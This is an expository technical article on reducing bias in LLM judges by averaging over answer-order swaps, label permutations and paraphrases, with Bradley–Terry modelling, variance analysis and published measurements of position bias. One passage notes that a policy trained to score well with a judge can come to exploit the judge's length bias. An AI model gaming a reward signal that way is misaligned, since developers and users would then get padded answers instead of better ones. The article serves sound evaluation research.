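# Symmetrization against judge bias: order swaps, label permutation, paraphrase averaging and length control

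## Judges, artifacts and irrelevant changes

Symmetrization is a way to reduce bias in judgments of quality. An evaluator shows a judge the same case several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers. The evaluator then combines the verdicts so that the judge's reactions to the change cancel out. The judge can be a survey respondent, a crowd worker or a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other models. Researchers began using the method with LLM judges in 2023, after finding that the verdicts often depended on the order of the answers.

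Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 to compare two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan. Answer A came from GPT-3.5 and answer B from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When A came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and noted that it covered dress code and language, which B left out. When B came first, GPT-4 preferred B as more detailed and mentioned its advice on titles and eye contact. Both explanations cite real features of the answers, so someone who read only one would have little reason to distrust it. Telling the judge to ignore the order does not solve the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, included that instruction in their prompt and still saw verdicts overturned when they swapped the answers.

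Two studies tested whether chance could explain the order effect. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open-weight judges on 100 pairs of answers, twice in the same order and once in the reverse order. Repetition changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge. However, these judges always produced the most probable next word, so identical prompts were almost certain to give identical verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test. They let their judges sample words at random, repeated a set of queries three times, and still concluded that random variation did not explain the order effect.

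### The basic terms

A *judge* is any person or model whose verdicts are used to measure quality. An *artifact* is a systematic part of a verdict that comes from something other than the quality being measured. One example is position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. An evaluator can average out a judge's random errors by asking the same question repeatedly, but this does not remove an artifact, which shifts the verdicts in a consistent direction.

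A *transformation* is a change to what the judge sees that should leave the correct verdict unchanged or change it in a known way. If the better answer is first and an evaluator swaps the two, the correct verdict changes from "first" to "second". In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) code a verdict as 1 if the judge prefers the first answer, −1 if it prefers the second and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge's verdict on the swapped pair is then the negative of the original.

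*Symmetrization* means collecting verdicts under a set of transformations, mapping them back to the original case and combining them. The mapping is easy to overlook. In the etiquette example, the raw verdicts agree because GPT-4 chose the first answer both times. Once mapped back to the answers, the verdicts contradict each other, because the first was for A and the second for B.

There are several ways to combine the judge's results from the two orders. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) applies this rule to 500 cases, which takes 1,000 calls to the judge, and records a tie even when an answer wins in one order and draws in the other. Wang and colleagues ask the judge to score each answer, then average its scores over both orders, which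 keeps more information. Suppose A gets 9 and B gets 6 when A comes first, while A gets 7 and B gets 8 when B comes first. The first rule gives a tie, but under averaging A wins by 8 to 7.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. When swapping the answers did not change the verdict, the judges that Shaik and colleagues tested matched the benchmark's reference verdict in only 60–69% of cases. When the verdict flipped, they matched it about half the time, about as often as guessing would. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass every swap test. A judge's *residual bias* is the bias that remains after symmetrization.

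### Scoring, comparing and choosing

Which artifacts can arise depends on what the evaluator asks the judge to do. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 10, so there is no order to swap, but other artifacts remain. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages, which have little training data. Zheng and colleagues write that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the evaluator changes the judge model.

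In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or, if the rules allow it, declares a tie. This makes fine distinctions easier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. Some prompts combine scoring and comparing. Wang and colleagues studied one that presents two answers together and has the judge score each, so an answer's score can depend on its position.

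The judge can also pick the best of three or more answers or the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The options usually carry labels such as "A" and "B", and label bias is a preference for an option because of its label. *Hearing the Order* (2025) cites earlier findings that both the order of the options and their labels can significantly change a language model's accuracy.

When the first answer is always labeled "Assistant A", a judge's preference for the first position is hard to distinguish from a preference for that name. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by renaming the assistants. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favored the first answer in 75% of cases before the renaming and 11% after, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name.

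The number of possible orders also grows with the number of candidates. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, which is a lot of judge calls for one verdict. Shi and colleagues use only as many orders as there are candidates, arranged so that each candidate takes every position exactly once.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Evaluators usually want a ranking, and for that they need a way to turn many separate comparisons into one quality number per competitor. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a quality *q* and assumes that only the difference between two qualities decides how often one beats the other:

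$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_a - q_b)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the quality difference. Equal qualities give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The logit, or logarithm of the odds, of "a beats b" is *q*<sub>a</sub> − *q*<sub>b</sub>. The logit scale is convenient for studying bias because an artifact can be added as another term.

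Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies the model to a taste test in which tasters compared four variations of a product, two at a time. The second variation beat the first in 112 of 140 comparisons. Bradley fits a positive "worth" to each variation, whose logarithm is the *q* above, and gets 0.108 for the first and 0.519 for the second. The difference in *q* is about 1.57, which predicts that the second variation would win 83% of the time, or about 116 times in 140. Tasters never compared the third variation with the fourth, but they compared each with the first two, so the model still implies that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time.

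The formula omits presentation order, so it assumes that a beats b equally often whichever comes first. With a position-biased judge, the probability that a wins depends on the order. If one competitor's answers always come first, the fitted model includes the advantage of that position in its estimate of the competitor's strength.

### The main methods

An order swap shows the judge the same two answers in both orders and combines the two verdicts. Label permutation moves the options among the available positions and symbols, then averages the judge's choices for each option's content. Paraphrase averaging puts the same case to the judge in several wordings and averages the results. Length correction is meant to remove the advantage an answer gets from length alone, either by changing the answer or by estimating statistically what the verdict would be at equal length. Questionnaires use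 reverse-worded items, which describe the same trait in opposite directions ("I am often tense", "I am usually relaxed"), and flip the scoring of one of them so that a habit of agreeing with everything cancels out.

Order swaps and label permutation change the arbitrary order or labels of the answers without changing their wording. The evaluator knows exactly how to map the verdict back to the original order or labels. The main exceptions are options that refer to other options, such as "both of the above".

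Length correction has no such guarantee, because it changes or models the answer itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests cutting answers to a fixed length before judging, but the cut may remove the step that made a long answer correct. Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter answers beyond what their content justifies. An answer is often longer because it contains more useful content, and a judge that prefers it for that reason is not biased. Ordinary pairs of answers seldom separate these two reasons for preferring the longer one, so Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list with no new information. A judge that preferred the padded answer was clearly reacting to something other than content.

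Rewording is risky for a similar reason. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with mathematical comparisons in which logically equivalent questions phrased with "more", "less" or "equal" pushed models toward the word in the question. The right answers were known, so the experimenters could be sure that the wording was irrelevant. Nobody can be as sure with an open-ended answer. When Zheng and colleagues studied whether judges favor their own writing, they could not easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

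### Why leftover bias matters

Feng and colleagues describe how the same kind of LLM judge compares finished models, supplies the reward signal during training, and picks the best of several candidate responses when a model is in use.

A judge's bias distorts the ranking of models. Rankings often use the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a baseline's. With ChatGPT as the judge, Wang and colleagues raised Vicuna-13B's win rate against ChatGPT from 2.5% to 82.5% only by showing Vicuna's answers second. Position bias persists in newer models but varies widely. *BayesJudge* (2026) finds a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost no preference in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

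When developers train or select a model, called a policy, to score well with a judge, they reward it for whatever the judge favors, whether or not that is quality. The policy can come to exploit a bias toward certain answer lengths, but not a bias toward the first answer, because it controls only the length of its answer and not the order. Training comparisons also tend to be hard, since the candidates often come from a single model and differ only slightly. Feng and colleagues built a set of such near-equal answers and found roughly 200% more inconsistency than on answers from models of very different ability.

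### From lifted weights to language models

In 1860 the German psychologist Gustav Fechner observed that the order in which people lifted two weights affected how they compared them, as *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* recounts. Experimenters responded by counterbalancing, or using each order equally often, or by varying the order at random. *Exploring Tactile Stimuli from a Wrist-Worn Device to Manipulate Subjective Time* describes an experiment on human perception that presents every pair in both orders and averages the two responses, much as Wang and colleagues do with LLM scores. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024), in *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*, pooled decades of experiments and found that order also affects how small a difference people can detect. Averaging the two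 orders evens out a bias toward one position, but it does not restore the ability to detect small differences that people lose in the worse order.

Statisticians, meanwhile, developed models of paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo described what is now called the Bradley–Terry model in the 1920s, in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*). Also in 1952, Henry Scheffé published an analysis of paired comparisons that allowed for order effects, and in 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added such effects to the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues were therefore applying an old remedy to LLM judges when they proposed swapping the answers in spring 2023. More recently, *DIAL* (2026) also takes a statistical approach,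 estimating the order effects of several LLM judges separately from how well those judges match human preferences.

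## What averaging over irrelevant changes removes

The order swap is a small case of an operation that works for any suitable set of irrelevant changes. Let $f(x)$ be a judge's score for a case $x$, and let $G$ be a set of changes that should not affect the correct score. The symmetrized score is the average over all versions of the case:

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

Here $gx$ is the case after the change $g$, and $|G|$ is the number of changes in the set. Mathematicians call the operation that turns $f$ into $\bar f$ the Reynolds operator. Some changes, such as a swap, alter the correct verdict in a known way. *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* (Sannai, Kawano and Kumagai, 2021) defines a second version of the operator for these changes, which maps each result back to the original case before averaging.

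The changes must form a group, meaning that making any two in a row has the same effect as a single change in the set, and that the set contains the reverse of each change. For example, "keep the order" and "swap" form a group of two, and the 24 ways to reorder four candidates, including leaving them as they are, form a larger one.

### Why the average is a projection

Suppose the evaluator starts with $hx$ instead of $x$, where $h$ is a change in the group. It then adds up the scores $f(ghx)$ for every $g$ in the group. The combined changes $gh$ also run through the whole group, in a different order, so the total is the same and $\bar f(hx) = \bar f(x)$. The averaged score therefore doesn't depend on which version of the case the evaluator started with, and averaging again changes nothing. Since averaging is also linear, it is a projection.

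Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use this to split any function into two parts, one that averaging leaves unchanged and one that it reduces to zero.

A judge's score can be written as the true quality plus an error, $f = q + e$. If the changes are irrelevant, $q$ is the same in every version, so averaging the scores gives $q + \bar e$, where $\bar e$ is the average error. Averaging removes any part of the error that averages to zero over the versions, but an error that is the same in every version stays at full size. For example, if a judge adds two points to every answer with bullet points, it adds them in both orders, and the average still includes them.

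Elesedy and Zaidi also show that $\bar f$ is the invariant function closest to $f$ in mean squared distance. Averaging is therefore the smallest correction that removes the dependence on order. It moves the judge's scores toward their average across orders, which may be far from the correct score.

Averaging works only if the changes leave the correct verdict the same, because it removes every score difference they cause, including those that reflect real differences in quality. Suppose an evaluator averages a judge's scores for a mathematical proof over random orderings of its steps. The judge may correctly mark down a version that uses a result before proving it, but after averaging, the original proof and its scrambled versions all get the same score.

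### Two answers in two orders

With two answers the split is easy to write down. Let $L(a,b)$ be the logit of the judge choosing the first-shown answer when $a$ comes first and $b$ second. Any such function is the sum of a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{L(a,b) + L(b,a)}{2}, \qquad A(a,b) = \frac{L(a,b) - L(b,a)}{2}$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves the symmetric part $S$ unchanged and reverses the sign of the antisymmetric part $A$. $S$ is order bias, the amount by which the judge favors the first position regardless of which answer is there. $A$ is the part of the judge's preference that stays with the answers when their positions change.

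To combine the two orders, the evaluator has to express both as support for $a$. With $a$ first, the logit for $a$ is $L(a,b)$. With $b$ first, it is $-L(b,a)$. The average of these two numbers is exactly $A(a,b)$, so $S$ cancels. (Elesedy and Zaidi use "symmetric" for the part that survives after mapping back, which here is the antisymmetric part.)

Suppose that answer $a$ is better by 0.5 logits, that the judge's style bias favors $b$ by 0.8, and that the first position is worth 1.5. Then

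$$L(a,b) = 0.5 - 0.8 + 1.5 = 1.2, \qquad L(b,a) = -0.5 + 0.8 + 1.5 = 1.8$$

The symmetric part, 1.5, is the position bias, and it cancels. The antisymmetric part is −0.3, so the judge still prefers $b$, the worse answer. Swapping the order doesn't remove the style bias because the style moves with the answer.

We cannot detect this style bias from the two logits, because a judge with no style bias would produce the same 1.2 and 1.8 if $b$ really were better by 0.3. *DIAL* cites a 2026 analysis by Xu and colleagues of when evaluators can separate such biases from quality.

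Position bias can also partly remain after a swap if its size depends on which answer comes first. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 to a long answer in first position but only 0.5 to a short one. Averaging over both orders removes the mean of the two bonuses, 1.0, but leaves half their difference, so the long answer keeps an unearned advantage of 0.5. A bonus that depends only on the pair, such as one that grows when two answers are hard to tell apart, cancels completely.

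### Turning two verdicts into one

The cancellation above happens on the logit scale, but evaluators often combine the two orders in other ways. In the example, the judge picks $a$ with probability 0.769 when $a$ comes first and 0.142 when $b$ comes first. The table shows the result for $a$ under five rules for combining the orders, first for this judge and then for one with the same style bias but no position bias.

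| Rule | Position effect of 1.5 | No position effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average the logits, then convert to a probability | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Average the two probabilities | 0.455 | 0.426 |
| Take the likelier verdict in each order and require agreement | tie | *b* wins |
| Sample a verdict in each order and count disagreement as half a win | 0.455 | 0.426 |
| Sample a verdict in each order and drop disagreements | 0.354 | 0.354 |

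Averaging logits removes a constant position effect exactly, but averaging probabilities does not, because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1. *DIAL* proves that, under its model, the averaged probability always favors the same answer as the averaged logit but lies closer to one half. In the example, the distance from one half shrinks by about 40%. With a position effect of 2.35, it would shrink by about two thirds. Two judges with the same preferences can therefore have different win rates after swapping simply because one has more position bias.

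The shrinkage also distorts rankings that use the Bradley–Terry model. If three models have true qualities of 0, 1 and 2, and a judge has a position effect of 1.5, averaging probabilities makes neighboring models appear 0.62 logits apart. The first and third should then be 1.25 apart, but their direct comparison gives 1.37, so no three quality scores fit all the comparisons. *DIAL* proves that this almost always happens when a judge has position bias. The error is often small, though, because averaging acts much like a change of scale over a moderate range of qualities.

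A practical drawback of averaging logits is that the evaluator needs the judge's probabilities, not only its verdicts. A judge that reasons before answering tends to put almost all its probability on one verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that GPT-4o's distribution over verdicts in pairwise comparisons had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without written reasoning and 0.002 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

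Where the probabilities vary, they are worth keeping. Wang, Zhang and Choi ran each comparison in both orders and either kept only the most likely verdict or used the whole distribution. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, using the distribution raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 58.9% to 68.6% without reasoning and from 68.9% to 74.2% with reasoning. For GPT-4o, the gain was less than one percentage point.

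If the evaluator has only sampled verdicts, the result depends on how it treats disagreements between the two orders. Counting a disagreement as half a win for each answer gives, on average, the same number as averaging the probabilities. Dropping disagreements removes the position effect, because the odds of $a$ winning twice against $b$ winning twice are $e^{L(a,b) - L(b,a)} = e^{2A}$. But it also exaggerates the judge's preference for $b$, doubling it on the logit scale from −0.3 to −0.6.

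Requiring the likelier verdict to be the same in both orders sets a threshold, because the orders agree only if the judge's preference between the answers, $|A|$, is larger than its position bias, $|S|$. With a position effect of 1.5, the result is a tie unless the judge would favor one answer with a probability above 82% without position bias. *BayesJudge* estimates position terms of about −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favor the second answer. If these are logits, the threshold for Haiku would be about 91%.

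In the example, the tie is the only one of the five outcomes that doesn't favor the worse answer, but it occurs only because the position bias is large enough to hide the style bias. Without position bias, the same rule declares $b$ the winner, as the last column of the table shows.

Whether declaring ties helps depends on the cases. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) measured how often judges agreed with humans on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions, and on adversarial cases from LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs. On MT-Bench, swapping and declaring ties raised agreement by 4.7 points for Gemini Flash and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 to 3.0 points for three other judges. On the LLMBar cases, the same method lowered agreement by 3 to 13 points because it replaced correct verdicts with ties on pairs that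 had a clear winner. Better prompts reduced the number of ties under the same rule.

Evaluators can also test a judge by checking whether its verdicts agree when the answers are swapped. *Amulet* (2025) counts a judge as correct only if it picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random then scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero, whereas both would score 50% if each order were scored separately.

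### Lower variance

Averaging also makes scores less variable. In the example, the judge's logit for $a$ is 1.2 in one order and −1.8 in the other, while the true difference is 0.5. The errors are 0.7 and −2.3, so the mean squared error is 2.89. The averaged logit is −0.3, so its squared error is 0.64. The reduction of 2.25 is the square of the position effect, 1.5.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove the general version. If $X$ is a random case and all versions of a case are equally likely, then

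$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \operatorname{Var} \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)\right]$$

The last term is the average spread of the judge's scores among versions of the same case, and averaging removes it. Chen and colleagues also prove that averaging leaves the bias unchanged. This is consistent with the claim that a swap cancels position bias, because whether the position effect counts as bias depends on how the order is chosen. If the order is fixed, the effect is a bias. If a coin toss decides the order, an answer gains from its position as often as it loses, so the effect is zero on average and appears as variance. The style bias does not depend on the order, so it remains in both settings.

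The result is closely related to the Rao–Blackwell theorem. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. By the theorem, replacing an estimate with its expected value given that summary never increases its expected squared error. If the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality, the unordered pair is such a summary, and the expected score given that pair is the average over the two orders.

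The guarantee covers squared error and other convex measures, but not the share of correct verdicts. In the example, a judge shown one random order picks the better answer, $a$, only when it comes first, which is half the time. After averaging, the judge always wrongly picks $b$, even though the averaged score is closer to the truth.

The choice of repetitions matters too, because repeating the same order leaves the whole 1.5 in place, whereas a swap pairs two measurements with opposite position errors. A swap is a reflection, meaning a change that undoes itself when repeated. Chen and colleagues note that averaging over a reflection is a case of antithetic variates, a method that reduces simulation noise by pairing runs with opposite errors.

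### Both orders, or one random order

An evaluator can halve the number of calls by showing each case once, in a random order. Each verdict still contains the full position effect, in one direction or the other, but the effect cancels in expectation, so the average over many cases comes close to the result of full averaging. Zheng and colleagues call random ordering the more aggressive option and write that it can work at a large scale.

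Random orders can still be the better use of a budget. Consider an evaluator who wants a model's overall win rate, can afford $N$ calls and has plenty of cases. Three things make the estimate vary. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance between cases in the model's order-averaged chance of winning, $\delta^2$ the variance from the order and $v$ the variance from the judge's random sampling. The variance of the estimated win rate is

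$$\frac{\tau^2 + \delta^2 + v}{N} \ \text{ for } N \text{ cases in one random order,} \qquad \frac{2\tau^2 + v}{N} \ \text{ for } N/2 \text{ cases in both orders}$$

Using both orders removes $\delta^2$ but halves the number of cases, so it is better only if $\delta^2$ is larger than $\tau^2$. In the example, $\delta$ is half the gap between 0.769 and 0.142, or about 0.31. If $\tau$, the standard deviation of the chance of winning across cases, is above 0.31, the evaluator does better with twice as many cases, each in one random order.

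This does not apply when new cases are unavailable, as with MT-Bench's 80 questions. There, using extra calls to judge the opposite order is better than repeating the original order. It also does not apply when each verdict matters separately, for instance when a judge picks one response to show a user.

Randomizing can also introduce bias when a nonlinear step follows the sampled average, as Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*. Picking a winner is such a step. In the example, the logit from one random order is −0.3 on average, the same as the fully averaged logit, but $a$ wins half the time under random orders and never under full averaging.

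A third option is to estimate the position effect and subtract it, which does not require showing any pair in both orders. Suppose an evaluator compares three models and always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A. The quality differences sum to zero around this loop, so the sum of the three logits is three times the position effect. *DIAL* tested such a correction on five order-sensitive judges, with only 5% of comparisons in the opposite order. Rankings that ignored order became markedly worse at predicting human preferences, while those that included an order effect stayed stable. The method assumes a judge's position effect is the same for every pair, whereas a swap cancels the effect even when it differs between pairs.

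### The cost of combining methods

When an evaluator averages over several kinds of change at once, the number of calls per case is the product of the number of variants of each kind. Two orders, five paraphrases of the instructions and two formats require 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 calls. Four candidates in every order, with every assignment of four labels and five paraphrases, require 24 × 24 × 5 = 2,880.

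The full set of combinations is necessary only if the effects interact, for instance if one paraphrase strengthens the preference for the first answer. If the effects add up on the logit scale, fewer calls are enough. With two orders and five paraphrases, the evaluator can test one paraphrase in both orders and the other four in a single order, which takes six calls instead of ten. Some changes can be combined without extra calls. If the first answer is always labeled "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", a swap changes both an answer's position and its label, so the same two calls cancel constant preferences for either.

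Sannai and colleagues call a subset of changes a Reynolds design if it gives the same average as the whole group for the functions in question. For a function that depends on only one of $n$ items, the $n$ cyclic shifts can replace all $n!$ orders, which is why Shi and colleagues could use only as many orders as candidates. The shortcut fails if the judge's score for a candidate also depends on which other candidate came just before it, because cyclic shifts keep most neighbors together. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses a similar design for judges that choose a score from a list, placing each score equally often in each position.

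When no such design is available, the evaluator can average over a random sample of the combinations. With $k$ independent draws, the variance from the irrelevant changes falls to $1/k$ of its original size, however many combinations exist. Twenty draws out of the 2,880 would shrink the typical leftover effect to about 22% of its size in a single call.

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, study a harder problem, in which one fixed set of changes must work for every function in a class. Under their conditions, the number of calls needed for exact symmetry grows in proportion to the size of the group, while the number needed for approximate symmetry grows only with the logarithm of that size. In their example, an average over five random rotations from a group of 100 already looks nearly symmetric. Small designs like the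 cyclic shifts can still be exact because they are meant for simpler functions.

An evaluator can average exactly over some changes and sample the others. For example, 20 calls can cover ten random combinations of paraphrase and format, each in both orders. The position effect then cancels within each pair, even if its size varies with the wording, and sampling error remains only for the other changes. If position is the largest artifact, this is usually better than drawing all 20 at random.

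### Changes that form no group or alter the truth

Paraphrases do not form a group, because a paraphrase has no exact reverse and a paraphrase of a paraphrase may not be in the evaluator's set. The averaged score can therefore depend on the original wording, and the effects of wording may not cancel out. For example, if a language model writes all the paraphrases in a formal tone, the judge's reaction to formality affects every score and stays in the average.

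Some of the earlier results still hold for averages over any distribution of changes, whether or not it covers a whole group. Christie and Aston (2024) analyze such averages in *Symmetry*. If the true value is the same in every version, the average introduces no new bias and can lower the variance. Its squared error is also never larger than the average squared error of the separate versions, as is true for any set of numbers. The average can still be worse than the best single version, but the evaluator seldom knows which one that is.

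Christie and Aston also note that if each change in a set leaves the truth exactly unchanged, so does reversing it or applying several in a row. This fails when a change preserves the truth only approximately. One paraphrase may shift a question's meaning slightly, and ten in a row may turn it into a different question.

Approximate changes create a trade-off between bias and variance, which Chen and colleagues analyze for averages over a group. Averaging more calls reduces the variance but not a shift in the truth that all versions share. Suppose each wording adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, and each paraphrase also lowers the true quality difference by 0.2. The original wording alone has an expected squared error of 0.36. Averaging four paraphrases reduces it to 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Averaging 100 reduces it to about 0.044, and more calls cannot bring it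 below 0.04.

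## Swapping the order of two answers

An order swap takes two calls to the judge. The first prompt shows answer *a* before answer *b*, and the second reverses them. The answer shown first is always labeled "A", so for the second prompt *BayesJudge* maps "A" to a vote for *b* and "B" to a vote for *a*, while a tie stays a tie. The evaluator then combines the two verdicts by one of the rules described earlier.

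If the judge may declare ties, judging a pair in both orders has nine possible outcomes. In three of them, the verdicts agree. In two, the judge picks the same position both times, which is a full reversal. In the other four, an answer wins in one order and ties in the other. Feng and colleagues count those four as inconsistent, while *BayesJudge* lists them separately from full reversals. Published inconsistency rates therefore depend on whether a study allowed ties and how it counted them.

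### Stability, consistency and fairness

Shi and colleagues define three measures. *Repetition stability* is how often, on average, the judge returns its most common verdict when it is given the same prompt several times. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs for which the same answer wins in both orders. *Preference fairness* measures which position the judge favors when swapping the order changes its verdict, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to +1 for one that always picks the second.

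The published formula for fairness is complicated, but without ties it reduces to a subtraction. Let $f$ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first position both times, and $s$ the share on which it picks the second both times. Then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - f - s, \qquad \text{fairness} = s - f$$

Order can affect a judge's choices even when its fairness is zero. For example, a judge that picks the first position in both orders on 20% of pairs and the second position in both orders on another 20% has a fairness of zero, but order decides 40% of its comparisons.

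Stability compares a judge's verdicts on repeats of the same prompt, and consistency compares its verdicts on the two answer orders, so a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect stability and zero consistency. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku mostly picked the second answer instead. Its stability was 0.90, but the same answer won in both orders on only 23% of pairs. Its fairness score was 0.75, which means nearly all the other pairs went to whichever answer came second.

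With two options and three repetitions per prompt, even a judge that picks at random has an average stability of 0.75, so a stability of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks.

### How large the effect is

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, they paired the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and required the judge to pick a winner. Position consistency ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The direction of the bias also changed with the task, so a measurement on one task may not hold for another. GPT-4 had almost no net preference on MT-Bench but leaned toward the first answer on DevBench, where GPT-4 Turbo leaned toward the second.

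The judges were more consistent when one answer was clearly better, as expected from the threshold derived earlier. However, part of this relationship comes from how the quality gap is measured. Shi and colleagues infer the gap from the judge's own win rates and count an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. If a judge reversed itself on every pair, all win rates would be one half and the measured gap would be zero, however different the answers were.

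Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by building an easy and a hard set of answers in advance. In the easy set, six models of very different ability answer each question. In the hard set, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A separate reward model, trained to score answers, gave more similar scores to the answers in the hard set, and human researchers needed 10.4 minutes per comparison there, versus 7.3 in the easy set. The hard set produced the roughly 200% more inconsistency mentioned earlier, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep their preferences consistent in nearly a quarter of its cases.

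To justify querying both orders, Feng and colleagues also measured three smaller judges on 1,120 pairs. The verdicts from the two orders were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. Random noise cannot explain the last figure, because if a judge without position bias draws each verdict independently from the same three options, its two verdicts disagree at most two-thirds of the time on average.

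Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word, and suppressed built-in reasoning where they could. They ran most of the judges three to five times on each pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, these judges changed their verdict after a swap in 9.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B.

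The average rose to 17.3% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct but often hard to identify. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%, and GPT-4o-mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. The share of verdicts that changed fell to about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most accurate judges on JudgeBench. Whether a pair is close enough for order to matter thus depends on how well the judge can tell the two answers apart.

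As in the DevBench example, Norman and colleagues found that a repeatable judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the audit, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, and also the most position-biased. Minimax M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap almost as often as Qwen, in 18.1% of cases, but had little net preference for either position and a lower reliability of 0.888. Its reversals apparently went in both directions, and some were probably noise. Repeating the same prompt would help a little with Minimax and hardly at all with Qwen.

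The audit's position bias score is the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. It ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, this score equals $|f - s|/2$ and cannot exceed half the share of changed verdicts. Yet Qwen's score is slightly higher than its share of changed verdicts, which is 0.189. Ties may be the reason, because even an unbiased judge picks the first answer less than half the time if it declares many ties. The shares of changed verdicts are easier to interpret.

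*BayesJudge* reports an even wider spread among three judges that compared summaries of the same text. The table shows the pairs on which each judge's verdicts conflicted. The last column gives the probability, implied by the fitted model, that the judge picks the second of two equally good summaries when it does not declare a tie.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs | First position twice | Second position twice | Position coefficient | Chance of picking the second |
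|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | 99% |

The model adds the coefficient to one answer's score and subtracts it from the other's, so the effect on the logit scale is twice the coefficient. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect is −4.7. This judge would give the same verdict in both orders only if it would favor one summary with a probability above 99% without position bias. Reading the coefficient as a logit gives a threshold of 91%, which is too low.

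### Why one study found almost no position bias

*A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* reports that position bias was at most 0.04 in five judges and calls it negligible. All five also appear in the audit by Norman and colleagues, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement. The audit also gives four of them low scores, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.057 for Llama 3.3 70B, but it gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125.

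The choice of metric can greatly change the measured bias. The five-judge study used 50 pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and calculated bias as the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second. A judge that notices the answers are identical can declare a tie. Suppose a judge has a position effect of 1.5 logits in favor of the first answer but declares a tie on 98% of identical pairs. It picks the first answer in about 1.6% of cases and the second in 0.4%, so its bias score is 0.01. Without a tie option, the same judge would pick the first answer 82% of the time and score 0.64.

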